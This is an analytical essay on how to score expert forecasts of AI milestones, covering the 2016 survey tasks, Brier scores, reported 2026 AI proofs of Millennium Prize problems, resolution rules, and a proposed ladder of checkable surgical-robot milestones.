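Nobody can score the forecast for surgeons yet. But in 2016 the same group of researchers also predicted when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, and by early 2023 enough of the predicted dates had passed for people to start checking those forecasts.

### The 2016 forecasts

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander compared the year by which the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of doing each task with the year AI first did it, as far as he and other judges could tell. By 2023 AI had done 11 of the 32 tasks. Alexander counted six tasks that AI did earlier than the median respondent expected and six that were late or overdue, although his table seems to contain at least seven late or overdue ones. AI had missed the year by which respondents were 90% sure it would succeed on only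 one task, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

Nine tasks had a 50% year before 2023, and AI had done only four of them. The six tasks that AI did early had all been dated to 2026 by respondents, and included writing simple Python programs. The split came out even because several tasks that looked easy were late and several that looked harder were early, so the errors roughly cancelled. The count was also premature, because tasks with later dates could already be early but could not yet be late.

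Another analyst graded the same tasks in February 2023 and summed up the experts' accuracy in one number, the Brier score. For *N* forecasts it is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where *p* is the probability someone gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For example, the median respondent who gave probabilities in 2016 put a 20% chance on machines being able to do a surgeon's job by 2036. That forecast will score 0.64 if they can and 0.04 if they can't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33.

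The analyst used the median answers of respondents who gave years. A task counts as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year, so the analyst compared what AI had publicly done by February 2023 with the tasks forecast to be feasible about a year earlier. The medians implied that about nine tasks would be feasible by then, and the analyst judged that ten were. The experts' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or had divided every wait by 1.5 (0.29), so they were about right on the overall pace.

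They were much less impressive on individual tasks. Shuffling their forecasts among the tasks gave a score of 0.31, which the analyst took as slight evidence that they knew which areas would progress fastest. But consider someone who expected nine successes out of 32 and knew nothing else. That person could have given every task a 28% chance, and with ten successes would have scored

$$\frac{10 \times (1-0.28)^2 + 22 \times (0-0.28)^2}{32} \approx 0.22$$

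which is almost as good as the experts. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the analyst rounded most of their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%. Still, their opinions about particular tasks seem to have added very little to a good guess at the total. A date for surgeons depends on exactly that kind of opinion.

The analyst also cautioned that laboratories may have done some tasks without telling anyone. Many of the verdicts were debatable, and the analyst thought the true number of successes could be anywhere from seven to fifteen. After a discussion with readers, the analyst changed two verdicts, which raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. Alexander's list of completed tasks differs by only one task, but the two scorers had compared notes, so their agreement isn't independent. Nobody has shown that people who forecast well over six years also forecast well over forty.

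### Future dates for finished tasks

To keep the survey rounds comparable, Grace and colleagues asked about all the old tasks again in 2022 and 2023, including any they thought AI had already done. As a result, the survey also tested what the researchers who answered it knew about AI's current abilities.

The researchers did badly on it. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a former champion of the World Series of Poker. In 2022 the median respondent expected AI to become good enough to win that tournament in 2027. Alexander found nine tasks that AI had done by 2023, and the median respondent in 2022 had dated all nine too late. Eight of them happened before respondents gave them even a 10% chance. (Those nine leave out two tasks, transcribing speech and filming a scene from a new angle, that he counts as done when he grades the 2016 forecasts.)

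Seeing finished tasks on a list of future ones may have confused respondents. Alexander could check this because ChatGPT came out about three months after the 2022 survey closed, and his judges thought it did five more of the tasks. No AI had done those five when respondents answered, so asking about them as future tasks was not misleading, but the median forecasts were still between four and ten years.

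His explanation is that respondents express difficulty as a number of years, so "six years" means "hard but not impossible" whether someone says it in 2016 or 2022. If respondents had done only this, every date would have moved six years later between the two surveys, whereas if they had been forecasting a date and had learned nothing new, the dates wouldn't have moved at all. The date for the typical task moved three years later. The surgeon's date also moved later between those rounds, which is consistent with this habit, but a real loss of confidence in robots would have had the same effect.

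The question format explains part of the error in the published aggregate dates. In the fixed-years framing, someone who knew that AI already played poker well enough could only answer 100% for all three years, and the fitting program then produced a date somewhere in the next decade. This can't explain Alexander's results, because he used the answers of people who gave a number of years and could have written zero.

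Some respondents may have read the tasks more strictly than the judges did. But if many AI researchers didn't know that a program had beaten poker champions, they are unlikely to know what robots can do in an operating theatre. As another sign of inaccuracy, Grace and colleagues note that answers to many questions differ so much that only a few respondents can be close to the truth.

The early scores will soon be out of date. Alexander lists 15 median forecasts from 2016 that fall in 2026, so anyone who repeats his exercise after that year will have 28 tasks whose median date has arrived, compared with his nine.

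### The history essay

To reach the essay milestone, AI must write a high-school history essay that a teacher would mark highly and that plagiarism detectors wouldn't flag. In 2016, the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of doing this by 2023.

The two scorers disagreed only on this task. ChatGPT's essays in its first months were often poor, and one teacher gave two of them no more than 9 out of 20, so the analyst marked the task as not done in February 2023. Alexander judged that AI did it later that year, exactly on the forecast date. AI's essays would almost certainly get good grades now, since experts often prefer its office reports to those of experienced professionals.

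The requirement to pass plagiarism detectors is harder to judge. In 2016 these programs searched for copied passages, and a newly written essay gets past them easily. Some schools now also use software that tries to recognise AI writing. If that counts, the task becomes harder whenever the software improves, and respondents in 2016 could hardly have been forecasting that. AI has done this task as the words were understood when people answered.

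### The five-kilometre race

To reach this milestone, a two-legged robot must beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. The best men cover that distance in under 13 minutes, or about 6.5 metres a second. In 2016 the median forecast for the milestone was 2026, and in 2022 it was 2032.

Both scorers marked the race as not done in early 2023, but robots have improved a great deal since then, so that verdict is out of date. The task's wording also makes later achievements hard to judge. Suppose a robot runs a half-marathon faster than the human record, on a closed road, with engineers following to change its battery. If it beats the record by a second, it is still too slow for this task, because the best runners go roughly 5% faster over five kilometres. If it beats the record by several minutes, a rich laboratory could almost certainly prepare it for the shorter race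 within a year, which makes the task feasible under the survey's definition. Under a rule that requires an actual race, the milestone can't be counted as reached until somebody holds one.

The description of the race also doesn't require the robot to find its own way, so a person could steer it by remote control. Most respondents probably imagined a robot that steered itself, because the race appeared on a list of tasks for AI.

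### The unsolved mathematical problem

In 2023 Grace and colleagues added a task in which AI is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics and must "solve one without more input from humans". Their main example was the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000 offered a million dollars each. Respondents expected AI to solve such a problem about 20 years after it writes a bestseller. In the chart of the 2023 forecasts, this task comes after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and just before surgery.

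Solving a much easier problem might meet the milestone if its wording is taken literally. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, some famous and some that few people ever worked on. An AI that solved an obscure one would have solved a long-standing unsolved problem, but hardly the kind respondents had in mind after reading about the Millennium Prize.

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof's example includes a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, and OpenAI says the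 proof settles two of the statements in the Clay Institute's version of the problem.

**Is the proof correct?** OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so a person still has to confirm that this statement accurately states the problem. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found its 166 pages very hard to follow, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

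Then, in October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the Lean proof is probably right, but the written proof, which people can try to read, has not been checked by computer.

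The Clay Institute will take much longer to decide. Its rules require publication in a suitable journal, at least two years of scrutiny and wide acceptance among mathematicians, according to *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, an article on the Swedish news site Dagens PS. Under these rules, the institute can't recognize a solution before the autumn of 2028, and it may have no reason to hurry, since OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

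**Did people help?** The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of how the work began. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems, so they set their unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. This is very close to the survey's task, including the list of problems.

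International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes how staff also directed the work in stages, first giving small groups of AI agents easier problems. After nearly 100 agents had settled a related question about the Euler equations, staff assigned about 10,000 to Navier–Stokes, and those agents finished in 88 hours.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) says that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. Choosing which problem 10,000 agents should work on is a form of human input, though a different one from supplying a mathematical idea.

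Human ideas may also have entered through OpenAI's own software. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had typed their drafts into that software. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model was trained on their sessions. In the statement that Willison quotes, Buckmaster says the company told him that the model had not looked up user data, but didn't answer when he asked about training.

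These doubts matter less than they seem to, because the survey allows a year for building a system. The staff's choices in September matter only if OpenAI couldn't have automated them by the following autumn, and it very probably could have. So the task most likely became feasible in 2026 or slightly earlier, more than 20 years ahead of the forecast.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Two organisations of Lean specialists reviewed the proof, which runs to about 17 million lines of code. Dagens PS reports that they have full confidence in it, so outsiders have endorsed this proof more clearly than OpenAI's. But it fails the survey's condition, "without more input from humans", because Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a version of the problem that he understood.

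(He and Buckmaster published another Navier–Stokes proof on the same day, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. As of Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, nobody outside their team had checked it.)

The Riemann proof would clearly count under a differently worded forecast. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and the median expert gave a 60% chance. If the proofs stand, this happened about 14 years before the deadline.

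### Four resolution rules

A resolution rule is how people decide whether a forecast event has happened. The three tasks above all came with the same rule, feasibility. One demonstration is enough to show that a task is feasible, but the absence of one never proves that it isn't, because perhaps nobody tried.

A milestone may go unmet because nobody has tried to reach it. This is a small problem for poker or essays, which somebody usually attempts, but a bigger one for surgery, where companies may earn more from machines that assist surgeons than from machines that replace them.

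**A measured threshold** avoids the problem by setting a test in advance. Alexander describes a question on the forecasting website Metaculus that counts an AI system as general if it can answer expert questions on any subject, pass programming interviews, assemble a LEGO set, do reasonably well in a Turing test and explain its choices. People can check each of these, but the list leaves out many human tasks, and developers who know what is on it can prepare for those tests specifically. For surgery, the threshold could be a complication rate.

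**Approval by a regulator** leaves a dated public record, so forecasters seldom argue about whether it happened. But regulators wait for a company to apply, and they approve a device for certain patients and conditions. They judge whether it is safe and effective enough for its stated purpose, and a robot could meet that standard without matching a good surgeon. Approval may also come years earlier in one country than in another. Counting actual use would be simpler still, but use depends on prices and patients' preferences, which the survey told respondents to ignore.

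**A vote of experts** can deal with a vague question because people can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw, but much depends on who votes. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. It convened five outside physicists to assess the claim, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they declared themselves satisfied two weeks later. They had checked that the Lean code stated the right problem, but they said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They may well be right, but it would be better if the company making a claim didn't choose its judges.

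### Forecasting the vote

The Forecasting Research Institute settles some of its questions by a vote, so that even a vague scenario can have a definite resolution. It described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked its panel what percentage of panelists would choose each one, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality. On average, experts expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

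The institute first reported these numbers as the chances that experts gave to rapid and slow progress. Critics objected that the scenario closest to reality may still be a poor match, so choosing it doesn't mean that it came true. They also objected that a share of votes isn't the probability of winning. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

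Two imaginary experts show how much this can hide. One is certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress. The other thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will, so the average share this person expects is

$$0.23 \times 100\% + 0.77 \times 0\% = 23\%$$

Two forecasters can both answer 23% even if one sees no chance that most panelists will choose rapid progress and the other sees a chance of nearly one in four. An expected share is the probability that a panelist picked at random will choose the scenario, but few readers would take "a 23% chance of rapid progress" to mean that.

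The institute accepted the criticism and reworded its report to match the question. It could also have asked for the chance that more than half the panel would choose each scenario. A survey about surgery that relied on a vote would need that second question too. Even then, its respondents would be forecasting the panel's opinion, so their forecasts could be correct even if the panel misjudged the robots.

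### One robot, four verdicts

Suppose that in 2035 a company publishes a trial of a robot that removes gallbladders. Hospitals randomly assigned 1,900 fairly healthy patients to the robot and 1,900 to average surgeons. In each group, 95 patients (5%) had complications. A surgeon was on call throughout and took over from the robot in 38 operations. No regulator has approved the robot for use outside the trial. Have machines matched surgeons at removing gallbladders?

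| Resolution rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility of an unaided machine | Unknown | Nobody has tried the robot without a surgeon on call |
| Complications no more than 2 percentage points above surgeons' | Yes | The rates are equal, and the trial is large enough to rule out a 2-point difference |
| A regulator's approval | No | The company hasn't got it |
| A majority of 50 surgeons and 50 AI researchers | Yes, by 55 to 45 | 40 of the researchers agree, but only 15 of the surgeons |

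Both of the yes verdicts are fragile. The surgeon on call may have prevented some complications. If none of the 38 patients had one, and we count each takeover as a failure, the robot's rate becomes

$$\frac{95 + 38}{1{,}900} = 7\%$$

which is a full 2 points worse than the surgeons' rate, so the robot fails the same test on the same data. Whoever writes the threshold has to decide in advance how to count takeovers.

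The result depends on the panel's mix of professions. If the panel had 80 surgeons and 20 researchers, and each profession split in the same proportions, only 24 surgeons and 16 researchers would say yes, and the vote would go against the robot by 60 to 40. Neither panel is obviously right. Surgeons know more about what the on-call colleague contributed, but they have a stake in the answer.

The "no" could become a "yes" within a year if the company applied for approval, even if the robot did not improve. The "unknown" is harder to resolve because a hospital would have to let the robot operate with no surgeon available, and it would first want evidence that this was safe.

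Under all four rules, the answer to the survey's actual question would be no. This robot doesn't do a surgeon's job better and more cheaply, because it only equals surgeons, and only in one operation on easy patients.

### Surgical milestones that people could check

A forecast about surgeons would be easier to score if the survey also asked about intermediate steps. The steps below are one possible set, each with an achievement and the evidence that would show it had been reached. All the numbers are debatable.

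| Step | What the robot does | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clips and cuts the gallbladder's duct and artery in living pigs | 59 successes in a row with nobody steering, on published video |
| 2 | Removes the whole gallbladder from living pigs | The same, including some operations in which the researchers cause bleeding |
| 3 | Removes gallbladders from selected patients with a surgeon in the room | At least 200 consecutive patients, with takeovers in no more than 5% and a report on each one |
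| 4 | Matches average surgeons in selected patients | A randomised trial with a 2-point margin that counts every takeover as a complication |
| 5 | Matches them in all patients, including emergencies, with no surgeon on call | Randomised trials, then a public registry large enough to detect rare injuries to the bile duct |
| 6 | Does better than surgeons, at a lower total cost, in the 20 most common operations | A separate trial for each operation, with costs that include theatre time and complications |
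| 7 | Does the whole job, from the first appointment to recovery | A trial that randomly assigns patients when their doctors refer them, and follows everyone for a year, including those who have no operation |

The 59 successes in the first step aren't arbitrary. A robot that failed in 5% of operations would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 59 of them without a failure:

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

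A run with no failures would be fairly good evidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. It would not rule out failures that happen once in a thousand operations, which is why the later steps need trials and a registry.

A survey should state who will judge each step and by what date the evidence must be public. It also needs a rule for companies that keep their animal results secret and go straight to patients. The simplest rule is to count every earlier step as done once a robot passes a later one. Then no step can be more likely by a given year than the step before it, so the organisers could spot inconsistent answers.

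The first two steps, unlike the old tasks, involve living tissue. If laboratories chose to attempt them, forecasters could learn within a few years how accurate their forecasts for these steps were. The seventh step is the closest to the survey's milestone, and the only one that would require hospitals to let a machine decide who needs an operation.
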